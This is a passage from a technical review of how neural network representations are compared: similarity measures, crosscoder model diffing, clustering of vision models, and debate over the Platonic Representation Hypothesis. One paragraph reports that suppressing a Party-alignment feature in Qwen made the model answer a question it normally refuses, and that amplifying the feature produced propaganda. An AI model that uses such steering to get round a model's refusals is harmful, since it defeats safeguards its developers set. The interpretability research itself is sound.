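Encoding similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.28 over the full range of the penalty, while the usual measures stayed above 0.93 up to a penalty of 10. Bertram and colleagues repeated the comparison at a penalty of 10 with 20 seeds. Encoding similarity averaged 0.96 for ordinary networks and 0.50 for penalized ones, so differences between seeds don't explain the gap. The usual measures did not differ significantly between the two sets.

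Grouping these networks by CKA would put the two sorts together, while grouping them by encoding would separate them. One group is enough for predicting accuracy on ordinary digits, but two would be better for predicting which neurons contribute to recognizing a 7, because the sets of neurons that different digits relied on overlapped less in the penalized networks. A high CKA is evidence that two networks arrange a set of inputs similarly, but not that they distribute computation among their neurons in the same way.

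It is less clear whether the two kinds of network behave differently. When the digits were heavily blurred, the penalized networks classified an average of 28% correctly and the ordinary ones 32%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. Bertram and colleagues also caution that the penalty changed both the sharpness of the neurons' responses and the connections between neurons, that the networks were shallow, and that nobody has checked their encoding measure against known differences in circuits. They did not test soft matching, which might also have detected the change.

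A high score may also reflect only a small part of a layer. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons could score close to the maximum on RSA and CKA when compared with the full population. Two networks could therefore score highly because a few of their neurons respond similarly, even if the rest respond differently.

### Features that a model has or lacks

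A similarity score reduces the comparison of two networks to one number. Biologists can classify organisms by such scores, but they also use *characters*, traits such as feathers that a species has or lacks. Unlike a table of scores, a table of characters shows which traits the members of a group share.

In an early study close to this approach, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their neurons by correlation. Some first-layer neurons had a correlation close to 1 with a neuron in another network. Others had no match much above 0.3, although the four networks were almost equally accurate. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

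When a neuron in one network has no matching neuron in another, the second network may still represent the same feature, spread over several neurons. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six neurons to cover variations in human faces while another uses five. A network may also represent more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore look for features among directions in activation space, assuming that each concept corresponds to one direction.

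A *sparse autoencoder* is a small auxiliary network that learns a long list, or dictionary, of such directions. It rebuilds each set of activations as a weighted sum of only a few of them. A *crosscoder* extends this to two models at once:

1. Both models process the same text, and researchers record their activations at a chosen layer.
2. The crosscoder turns the two sets of activations into a single list of features, with only a few active at a time.
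3. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B. The crosscoder rebuilds A's activations from the first set of directions and B's from the second.
4. Training reduces the combined error of the two reconstructions.

If dₐ and d_b are a feature's directions in the two models, its relative strength in A is

R = ‖dₐ‖ / (‖dₐ‖ + ‖d_b‖).

An R near ½ indicates a shared feature, and an R near 0 or 1 indicates a feature that belongs almost entirely to one model. A feature with lengths 3 and 1 has an R of 0.75, which falls between these cases, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. The method also favors shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models reduces the combined error more than a feature that helps rebuild only one.

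Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the design to counter this tendency in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They divided the dictionary into a shared section and an exclusive section for each model, and set each exclusive feature's direction in the other model to zero. In tests on artificial data with known features, this version found more of the truly exclusive features, but it usually also wrongly labeled more features as exclusive.

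They used it to compare language models from different developers, with 5% of the dictionary reserved for exclusive features. Comparing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Suppressing the Qwen feature made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and amplifying it made the model produce propaganda. Amplifying the Llama feature made that model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

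In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

To check independently of the dictionary that these features were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each feature's direction, amplified the feature in one model and its translation in the other, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. All the political features and the copyright feature got the highest score for exclusivity. They also tested the dictionary's shared section by using it to translate a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

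Some of these features would be more reliable traits for classification than others. In five runs of the method on Llama and Qwen, which differed in random seed or in the size of the exclusive sections, the Party feature appeared every time and the American feature four times. Features for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared only two or three times. If a trait's appearance depends on the dictionary's settings, its absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

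The number of exclusive features is even less informative, because the researchers choose the size of the exclusive sections. Two identical models would still have exclusive sections of the chosen size. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most features in these sections do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend using the method to find candidates to test.

They also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense. Llama may well contain information about the Party's positions, but it has no single direction that works as Qwen's does. A character of this sort describes how a model represents something, but gives little evidence of what information the model contains.

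Pairwise comparisons would not be enough to classify many models, because each crosscoder learns its own dictionary. A feature from the Llama–Qwen comparison doesn't automatically correspond to one from the GPT–DeepSeek comparison. Researchers would have to train one dictionary on all the models together or match features between dictionaries, and any matching errors would carry over into the table of characters. Crosscoders can also work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy, and such pairs are the most likely to appear in a lineage record.

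Sharing a feature is not evidence of common descent. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) states that its method does not determine where an exclusive feature came from. Developers may have trained the behavior deliberately, or it may have emerged from the data unintentionally. The DeepSeek model could also have inherited its Party feature from the Qwen3 base it was built on. To find out, researchers would have to look for the feature in the base model as it was before DeepSeek's training.

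## Whether groupings follow architecture, training objective or data

With a similarity measure and a set of test inputs, researchers can compare dozens of networks and see which ones group together. They can then check whether the groups match the networks' architecture, training data or *objective*, the quantity that training is designed to improve.

Most image networks are trained with one of three kinds of objective. A *supervised* network learns to reproduce labels people have attached to images. A *self-supervised* network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in missing parts or giving matching outputs for two altered copies of the same image. An *image–text* network learns to match images with captions.

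A simple way to estimate a factor's influence is to compare the average similarity of pairs of networks that share it with the average for pairs that don't. *MOSAIC* (2026) uses this method to compare the influence of architecture and training objective in networks that analyze images of tissue.

Comparing pairs of networks that share a factor with pairs that don't gives misleading results when the factors vary together. Suppose any two networks have a similarity of 0.3, plus 0.1 if they share an architecture and 0.3 if they share a training objective. In a collection of two supervised convolutional networks and two self-supervised transformers, pairs of the same type score 0.7 and mixed pairs score 0.3, so architecture and objective each appear to add 0.4. Adding one self-supervised convolutional network would separate the two effects, because it would score 0.4 with the supervised convolutional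 networks and 0.6 with the transformers.

### A typology of 35 vision models

*A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 vision networks. All of them learned from ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, so differences in training data cannot explain how they group.

The collection has 14 supervised convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGGs and ResNets) and four supervised vision transformers. Another four are ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks that borrow design ideas from transformers. Four more are Swin transformers, which process an image in local windows much as convolutional networks do. The remaining nine are self-supervised: four ResNet-50s and five vision transformers.

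Wu and colleagues recorded activations just before the output layer and compared every pair of networks by seven measures: representational similarity analysis (RSA), linear CKA, soft matching, Procrustes, linear prediction and two versions of CCA. SVCCA first discards the directions in which activations vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

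They then asked how well each measure separated six families: the supervised convolutional networks, the supervised transformers, ConvNeXt, Swin, and the self-supervised networks of each architecture. Their main score, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = (μ_w − μ_b) / √[½(σ_w² + σ_b²)].

Here μ_w and σ_w² are the mean and variance of the similarities within a family, and μ_b and σ_b² are the mean and variance of the similarities between two families. A d′ of 0 means that networks in the same family are no more alike on average than networks from different families. The table gives the 2025 figures for ImageNet images. In the February 2026 revision, d′ is 2.09 for linear prediction and 12.42 for the fusion of all seven measures.

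| Measure | d′ |
| --- | --- |
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |
| Fusion of all seven | 11.84 |

Measures that ignore more kinds of difference between networks generally separate the families less well. Among measures that fit one network's activations to another's, separation (d′) is highest for soft matching, which only pairs up neurons. It is lower for Procrustes, which also allows rotations, and lower still for linear prediction, which allows any linear map. Wu and colleagues infer that the arrangement of inputs and the responses of single neurons are specific to a family, while the information a linear map can extract is more widely shared. They leave open whether the weaker separation reflects convergence between families, the demands of the task or a limitation of the measures.

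The seven measures are not all independent. Wu and colleagues note that RSA and linear CKA are mathematically equivalent with suitable centering, which would explain their nearly equal scores. The two versions of CCA also agree closely.

### Fusing the seven comparisons

To combine the measures, Wu and colleagues adapted *similarity network fusion*, a method that biologists use to combine several sorts of molecular data. It treats each measure's results as a graph, with a link between every two networks:

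1. For each measure, average a pair's similarity in the two directions (which can differ for linear prediction) and subtract it from 1 to get a distance.
2. Convert each distance to a link strength that falls steeply as the distance grows. How steeply depends on how close the two networks are to their five nearest neighbors.
3. Make a second, sparse copy of each graph, in which each network has links only to its five nearest neighbors.
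4. Update each measure's full graph using the graphs of the other six.
5. Repeat the update several times, then average the seven graphs.

Apart from a small adjustment for numerical stability, the update in step 4 is

new P(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ S(i, k) · P̄(k, l) · S(j, l),

where S holds the sparse links for the measure in question and P̄ is the average of the other six full graphs. Two networks therefore end up with a strong link if the neighbors of one have strong links to the neighbors of the other. A link that only one measure supports tends to fade.

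Wu and colleagues then applied hierarchical clustering to the fused graph. This starts with each network in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, producing a tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the clusters. They report up to six.

Some clusters follow architecture. Supervised ResNets group together, as do supervised VGGs and supervised vision transformers. But the self-supervised ResNet-50s group with self-supervised transformers rather than with the supervised ResNets, so for them the training objective matters more than whether a network is convolutional or a transformer. ConvNeXt and Swin group with the masked autoencoders, which are vision transformers trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

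The self-supervised cluster reported by Wu and colleagues contains seven of the nine self-supervised models. They describe it as containing all of them, but it leaves out the masked autoencoders, which are also self-supervised. The seven learned, by various methods, to give compatible outputs for altered versions of the same image, so the cluster seems to reflect that objective rather than the absence of labels.

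Masked autoencoders also stand apart in *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), where they matched human color perception best among eleven image encoders on a measure of graded similarity. A plausible reason is that rebuilding pixels forces a network to keep low-level detail such as color. The encoders also differed in data, size and recipe, so the paper treats the result as an association, not an effect of the training objective alone.

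The reason ConvNeXt and Swin group with the masked autoencoders is less clear. Wu and colleagues suggest that modernized architectures and masked reconstruction lead to similar solutions. ConvNeXt's developers also trained it with a recipe close to Swin's, which could explain why those two resemble each other, but not why they resemble masked autoencoders.

### Family separation and discrete groups

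A measure gets a high d′ score by recovering families that people defined in advance. Wu and colleagues counted self-supervised ResNets and self-supervised transformers as two families, then reported as their most striking finding that the two belong together. A measure that didn't separate the two would have scored poorly on that pair. A high d′ score therefore shows that a measure agrees with the usual labels, but not that it is the right one for discovering new groups.

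*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, ranks four of the measures on the same 35 networks and acknowledges the problem. It describes the requirement that families cluster separately as a human intuition, and notes that networks from different families may sometimes converge. Its d′ values are the same as those in the typology, so it isn't independent support for the ranking.

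The paper reports a second statistic, the AUC for telling pairs within a family from pairs that span two families. RSA scores 0.926, soft matching 0.899, Procrustes 0.898 and linear prediction 0.814. Soft matching and Procrustes have nearly the same AUC, although their d′ values are 3.59 and 3.03. AUC depends only on the order of the similarities, so soft matching's higher d′ seems to come from how far apart the scores lie rather than from ranking same-family pairs above cross-family pairs more often.

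This sensitivity to spacing matters much more for the fused graph. Suppose the similarities within two families are 0.8 and 0.7 and those between them are 0.6 and 0.5. The means are 0.75 and 0.55 and both variances are 0.0025, so d′ is 4. Setting every similarity below 0.65 to zero reduces the variance between families to 0 and raises d′ to about 21, although it adds no information about the networks.

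Fusion exaggerates differences in a similar way, though more gradually. If two networks each have an average distance of 0.2 from their five nearest neighbors, doubling the distance between the two from 0.2 to 0.4 makes their link about 16 times weaker under the settings Wu and colleagues used. The updates then repeatedly reinforce links within neighborhoods. Fusion could therefore sharpen the boundaries in a collection that varies smoothly from one type of network to another.

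The rise in d′ from about 4 to about 12 is therefore not independent evidence that the groups are discrete. Neither is the correlation of 0.982 that Wu and colleagues report between the tree and the fused graph, because the graph already contains the exaggerated differences. Fusing the measures may still remove noise, and it separated the families better than averaging the measures did. But averaging doesn't sharpen neighborhoods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from combining information. Running the same procedure on artificial networks that vary smoothly would give a better idea.

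Wu and colleagues support the typology by repeating the analysis on Ecoset, another large photograph collection, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fusion gave the best separation on all four sets of images. On CIFAR-10, the supervised networks clustered as before, but the clusters of self-supervised networks changed, which weakens the evidence for the most interesting group, which spans different architectures.

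The February 2026 revision also cites brain recordings in support. Checking whether members of a cluster make similar errors or respond alike to fine-tuning would test the clusters more directly, but Wu and colleagues leave both questions to future work. They also used one public copy of each network, so it is unknown whether retraining the networks from new seeds would produce the same clusters.

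### Studies that rank the factors differently

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, also favor the training objective, but as an explanation for how consistent the similarities between models are across datasets. They measured CKA between 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the pairwise model similarities from every two datasets. A high correlation means that models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, even if the scores there are lower overall.

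Similarities between models were most consistent across datasets among self-supervised models, and less consistent among supervised and image–text models. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors. Similarity varied most between datasets for moderately similar pairs, and changed little for very similar and very dissimilar ones. Groups based on training objective should therefore be most reliable where their members are very similar, and least reliable where they are only moderately similar.

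This seems at odds with the CIFAR-10 result, where the self-supervised clusters were the ones that changed. Both findings can be true, because a small change in similarity may move a network to another cluster while hardly affecting a correlation over many pairs. Ciernik and colleagues also used a much wider range of models, many trained on different data, and they caution that objective, data, architecture and size often vary together in their collection.

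*The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) found that networks grouped primarily by architecture. It compared ResNets with several vision transformers, using CKA and Procrustes on 5,000 enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The transformers formed a close cluster, and the ResNets formed a looser one.

None of the ResNets in this comparison was self-supervised, so it could not have revealed a group like the one in the typology. The transformers had different training objectives, but the supervised networks, the self-supervised DINOv2 and the image–text network CLIP still clustered together. This is evidence that groupings follow architecture, though it comes from only a few networks, and the vision part of one of them, LLaVA, is a CLIP encoder.

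Training data outweighs architecture in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), at least on familiar inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models that process molecules, materials, proteins or text. Their main measure is a variant of CKA that concentrates on which inputs are near neighbors in both models. They used it to build a tree, which grouped the models first by training dataset, then by equivariance and then by architecture. (In an equivariant model, rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it.)

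The clearest comparisons involve *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces between them. In one comparison for materials, sharing training data mattered more than sharing an architecture. An eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to an EqV2 model trained on the same dataset than to an eSEN model trained on a different one, MPTrj.

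On molecules unlike most of the potentials' training data, the models instead clustered by architecture, and almost all of them predicted energies poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that groupings depend mainly on training data for familiar inputs and on architecture for unfamiliar ones. This is probably because training shapes how a model responds to the kinds of input it has seen, so architecture has more influence on its responses to other kinds.

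The effects of data are hard to separate fully from those of other factors. OMat24 and MPTrj use different settings for the quantum calculations that supply the correct energies, so models trained on them learn from somewhat different energies as well as different structures. The training method can also have an effect similar to that of architecture. Orb V3 models have no built-in equivariance, but a version trained with a penalty that encourages it was strongly similar to equivariant models, while a version trained without the penalty was not.

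There is much less evidence for language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base on pairs of related words and concepts. The first three are *causal* models, which process each token using only earlier tokens as context. FLAN-T5 has an encoder that also uses later tokens.

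In the middle layers, CKA between causal models was 0.16 to 0.42, while CKA between FLAN-T5 and the causal models was at most 0.11. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, by this measure, architecture predicts similarity better than developer or data source. However, no two models came from the same developer, and FLAN-T5, the only model with a different architecture, also had a different training objective.

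CKA is a doubtful measure here. It was about 0.01 between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 after training, but 0.81 to 0.82 between versions with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few extremely large activations that dominate the score. On a second measure, based on how many nearest neighbors an input has in common in two models, the trained versions were more alike than the random ones. But the architectures were no longer clearly separated, with scores of 0.19 to 0.43 between causal models and 0.10 to 0.40 between those models and FLAN-T5.

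In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) studied 27 text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors so that a search engine can find related ones. They described each model's cloud of vectors by properties such as dimension, density and clustering, and found that models grouped by family rather than size. They attribute this to architecture and training data. Shared descent could also contribute, because some families contain models built on the same base model, such as three built on Mistral 7B.

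### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement follows from the choice of networks, inputs and measures.

| Study | Networks | What the networks have in common | Measure | Factor that groups them best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 35 image networks | Training data | Fusion of seven | Objective in one large cluster, architecture in others |
| Sirikova and Chan | A few image networks | Neither data nor objective | CKA and Procrustes | Architecture |
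| Edamadaka and colleagues | 59 scientific models | Similar objectives among the interatomic potentials | CKA variant based on neighbors | Data on familiar inputs, architecture on unfamiliar ones |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Four language models | No developer in common | CKA and shared neighbors | Architecture by CKA, unclear by shared neighbors |

A factor that is the same for every network cannot explain how they group, so the two results are compatible. In the typology of vision models, the data was the same for every network, and the objective outweighed architecture. The interatomic potentials differed little in their objective, and data outweighed architecture in how they grouped.

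The conflict between the typology and Sirikova and Chan is harder to resolve, since both cover convolutional networks and transformers with several objectives. The choice of similarity measure probably matters here. When Wu and colleagues clustered their networks by RSA alone, the most noticeable division was between convolutional networks and transformers, although it was blurred. Sirikova and Chan found a similar result with CKA, which behaves much like RSA. The claim that the objective can override architecture therefore depends heavily on the fused graph.

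The choice of inputs may also contribute. Sirikova and Chan used CIFAR-10 images, and the self-supervised clusters in the typology also changed on those images. The scientific models show that changing the inputs can completely reverse the order of the factors. However, those inputs were chemically unlike most of the potentials' training data, whereas CIFAR-10 contains ordinary photographs, so the same explanation may not apply.

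How important a factor appears also depends on how much it varies among the networks being compared. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ mainly in size, while a ResNet and a transformer have different basic operations. Architecture would therefore look less important in a collection of ResNets than in one that also included transformers. Geneticists face the same problem with heritability, since the share of variation that genes explain depends on how much the environment varies in the population.

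### Conclusions that do not depend on the ranking

The training objective affects representations even when the architecture stays much the same. In the typology, RSA and soft matching reliably separated supervised from self-supervised convolutional networks without any fusion. Two ResNet-50s may therefore have different representations even if their configuration files match.

For materials models on familiar inputs, there is good evidence that data can matter more than architecture, because researchers could compare models that shared one but not the other. This evidence doesn't show that the same holds for photographs or text. For language models, current results don't support a firm ranking of architecture, objective and data.

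These factors may also explain less about what networks share than about how they differ. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and Pereira (2026) broke down object similarities from 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Differences in architecture, objective, data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were common to many models.

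Better evidence would come from networks trained for the purpose. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained self-supervised DINOv3 transformers from scratch, varying their size, the amount of training and the type of image. All three factors affected how closely the networks resembled brain recordings, and their effects depended on one another.

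If such interactions also affect how networks group, architecture, objective and data may have no single order of importance. An experiment on grouping would need every combination of several architectures, objectives and datasets, with more than one seed per combination. Three of each, with five seeds per combination, would require 135 training runs.

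## Whether capable networks converge on one representation

Sorting networks by their internal structure is useful only if training leaves lasting differences between them. If all capable networks converge on one representation, the groups should grow more alike as models improve, until the strong networks form a single group and only the weak ones still vary. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, mostly by comparing image networks with language models, which differ in both objective and data.

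### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and types of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The paper compares photographs and sentences to these shadows, and claims that a network trained on either will come to represent the world that produced both.

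Image networks don't accept text, so comparing them with language models takes paired inputs. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave each picture to an image network and its caption to a language model, then measured *neighbor overlap*. For each item i, let N₁(i) be the k items whose activations are most similar to those of i in the first network, and let N₂(i) be the same for the second. The overlap is

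s = average over all i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

where |·| is the number of items in a set. Suppose k is 2 and the item is a beach. If its neighbors are a lake and a desert in the image network, but a lake and a hotel in the language model, the item scores ½. Two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbors and 1,024 items.

Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning 1.6 of every ten neighbors matched, compared with 0.1 of every ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with most of the differences still unexplained.

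"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks tended to place the same images near each other, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other. This would fit with structural groups disappearing as models improve, but the similarities are averages over models of similar ability, so they don't show whether the strong models still divide by objective or architecture.

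### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why capable networks might converge. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one, while small networks may settle on different approximations. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which could keep large ones from using their spare capacity in different ways.

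These pressures could rule out many representations and still leave more than one. If several quite different representations served all the tasks equally well, networks might divide into a few stable groups instead of converging on one.

For an idealized case, Huh and colleagues derive a single endpoint. They assume a world of discrete events and a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data and suitable conditions, the dot product of the network's activations for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

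ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If a and b each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.02, the ratio is 2 and the logarithm is about 0.69. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. The pictures then occur together exactly as often as the descriptions, so an image network and a language model have the same target.

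Real captions leave out much of what a picture contains, and many pictures fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can't converge fully if their inputs carry different information. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions raised the overlap. They also limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialized network may do better with a shortcut.

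### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a February 2026 reanalysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, argues that similarity scores can rise with model size even when networks have nothing in common. One reason is that width biases CKA toward 1 when researchers use few inputs. In the extreme case of two inputs, centering makes each network's activations for them exact opposites, so linear CKA is 1 for any two networks that distinguish the inputs at all.

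The effect shrinks with more inputs but persists. On 1,024 inputs, if each layer spreads its variance evenly over 100 directions, unrelated layers have an average CKA of 100/1,023, or about 0.10. With 400 directions the average is about 0.39. Wider layers tend to use more directions, so they look more similar by chance. The chance level of neighbor overlap doesn't depend on width.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many random scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. For example, one die roll averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

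Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a null model:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer, and record the new maximum.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find a threshold, τ, that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Replace the original maximum s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

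Shuffling removes any real correspondence but leaves the models' width and depth unchanged. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are about 0.29 and 0.27, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no agreement after the correction, which suggests that the models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are.

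Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge only on local neighborhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbors. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence for global convergence than 0.86, but it isn't evidence that global convergence is absent.

### Neighbors in larger collections

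How local a neighborhood is depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of 1,024 items, ten neighbors make up about 1%, and the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In a collection of a million, the image network's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection to 15 million captioned pictures. The overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbors, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The overlap between two image networks or between two language models was still 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million. When the number of neighbors was always 1% of the collection, the overlap between the image network and the language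 model stayed about the same.

Similarly, in a collection of a million items, stronger language models no longer agreed better than weaker ones with the image network on the ten nearest neighbors, but they still did on the nearest 1%, or 10,000 items. The agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is therefore quite coarse.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the size of the collection. An item's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. In collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures, each doubling in size reduced the overlap by about a third for typical pairs of a vision and a language model, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by under 1% for language models that differed only in their seed.

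The effect of scale is no defense of the stronger Platonic claim, because two networks with the same representation would agree on neighbors at every scale. Because of this effect, scores from collections of different sizes are comparable only if the neighbors make up the same share of each collection.

Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that language models would keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improved. When they measured language ability with tests of reasoning and general knowledge, newer models' overlap with the image network DINOv2 leveled off. With two older measures of language ability, the earlier upward trend partly continued. DINOv2 stayed the same while the language models improved, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

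Missing detail in captions explains part of the gap between vision and language models. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions increased agreement between the two, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words and remained well below the agreement among vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

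Their own figures make that contrast less sharp. By RSA, agreement falls short of the level between vision models by about as much for the arrangement of whole categories as for the arrangement of pictures within a category. Within a category, agreement reached 77% to 85% of that level. For whole categories it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models.

### Links and distances

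*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up two differences between similarity measures. Neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close together, while CKA is global and also depends on how far apart the inputs are. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from either the scale or the use of distances.

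To separate these, You and colleagues use a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. They measure the share of links that two models' trees have in common, ignoring link lengths. They find that this overlap, after the same correction for chance, generally rises with model size in the 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues studied, and conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

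The spanning tree captures less global structure than it seems to, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbor. For four points on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 7. Only the link from 1 to 5 joins points that are not nearest neighbors, and only that link shows how the two clusters connect. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were nearest-neighbor links. Nearly all pairs of models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap did not clearly increase with model size. Spanning trees therefore provide only weak evidence of global convergence.

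The other half of the study, on distances, holds up better. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length. If D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths, each relative to the typical scale of its model, the weight is

w = exp(−|ln(D₁/D₂)| / τ),

where τ is now a tolerance, not the threshold in the correction for chance. With τ = 1, the weight is the shorter length divided by the longer one, so a 10% mismatch gives 0.91. With τ = 0.1 the same mismatch gives 0.39, and with τ = 0.01 it gives less than 0.0001.

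At a tolerance of τ = 1, the weighted scores kept 86% of the neighbor overlap and 83% of the tree overlap. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. A stricter tolerance inevitably lowers the scores somewhat, but the rise in agreement with model size also weakened at both scales. The distances seem moderately similar between models, but don't seem to become nearly equal as the models grow.

### Whether the correction hides a real trend

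In October 2026, Shi and colleagues questioned the correction for chance because the highest score may come from one pair of layers while the threshold depends mostly on another. Suppose we compare two layers of a small language model with one layer of an image network. The first language-model layer scores 0.50 where chance gives 0.10, and the second scores 0.45 where chance gives 0.40. The maximum score is 0.50, but the maximum after shuffling is about 0.40, so the corrected score is about 0.17.

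In a larger model, the first layer scores 0.55, with chance still at 0.10, and the second scores 0.52, with chance at 0.50. The corrected maximum falls to 0.10, even though the first layer's score, corrected separately, rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

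| Family | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the original scores rose faster with size than the largest chance level did. When Shi and colleagues used only the middle or last layer instead of the maximum, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. The way the correction treats the maximum can therefore explain the loss of the global trend, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

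But their explanation is incomplete. If the mismatch between layers were the whole problem, correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum should solve it. Shi and colleagues predicted that this correction would preserve the direction of the trend in LLaMA-1, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The shuffling method is still a valid test of whether two models are more similar than chance, but it is less reliable for comparing how much similarity exceeds chance across models.

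Another result from Shi and colleagues challenges the Aristotelian hypothesis. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that agreement on neighbors, too, can depend on how researchers prepare the data.

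### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

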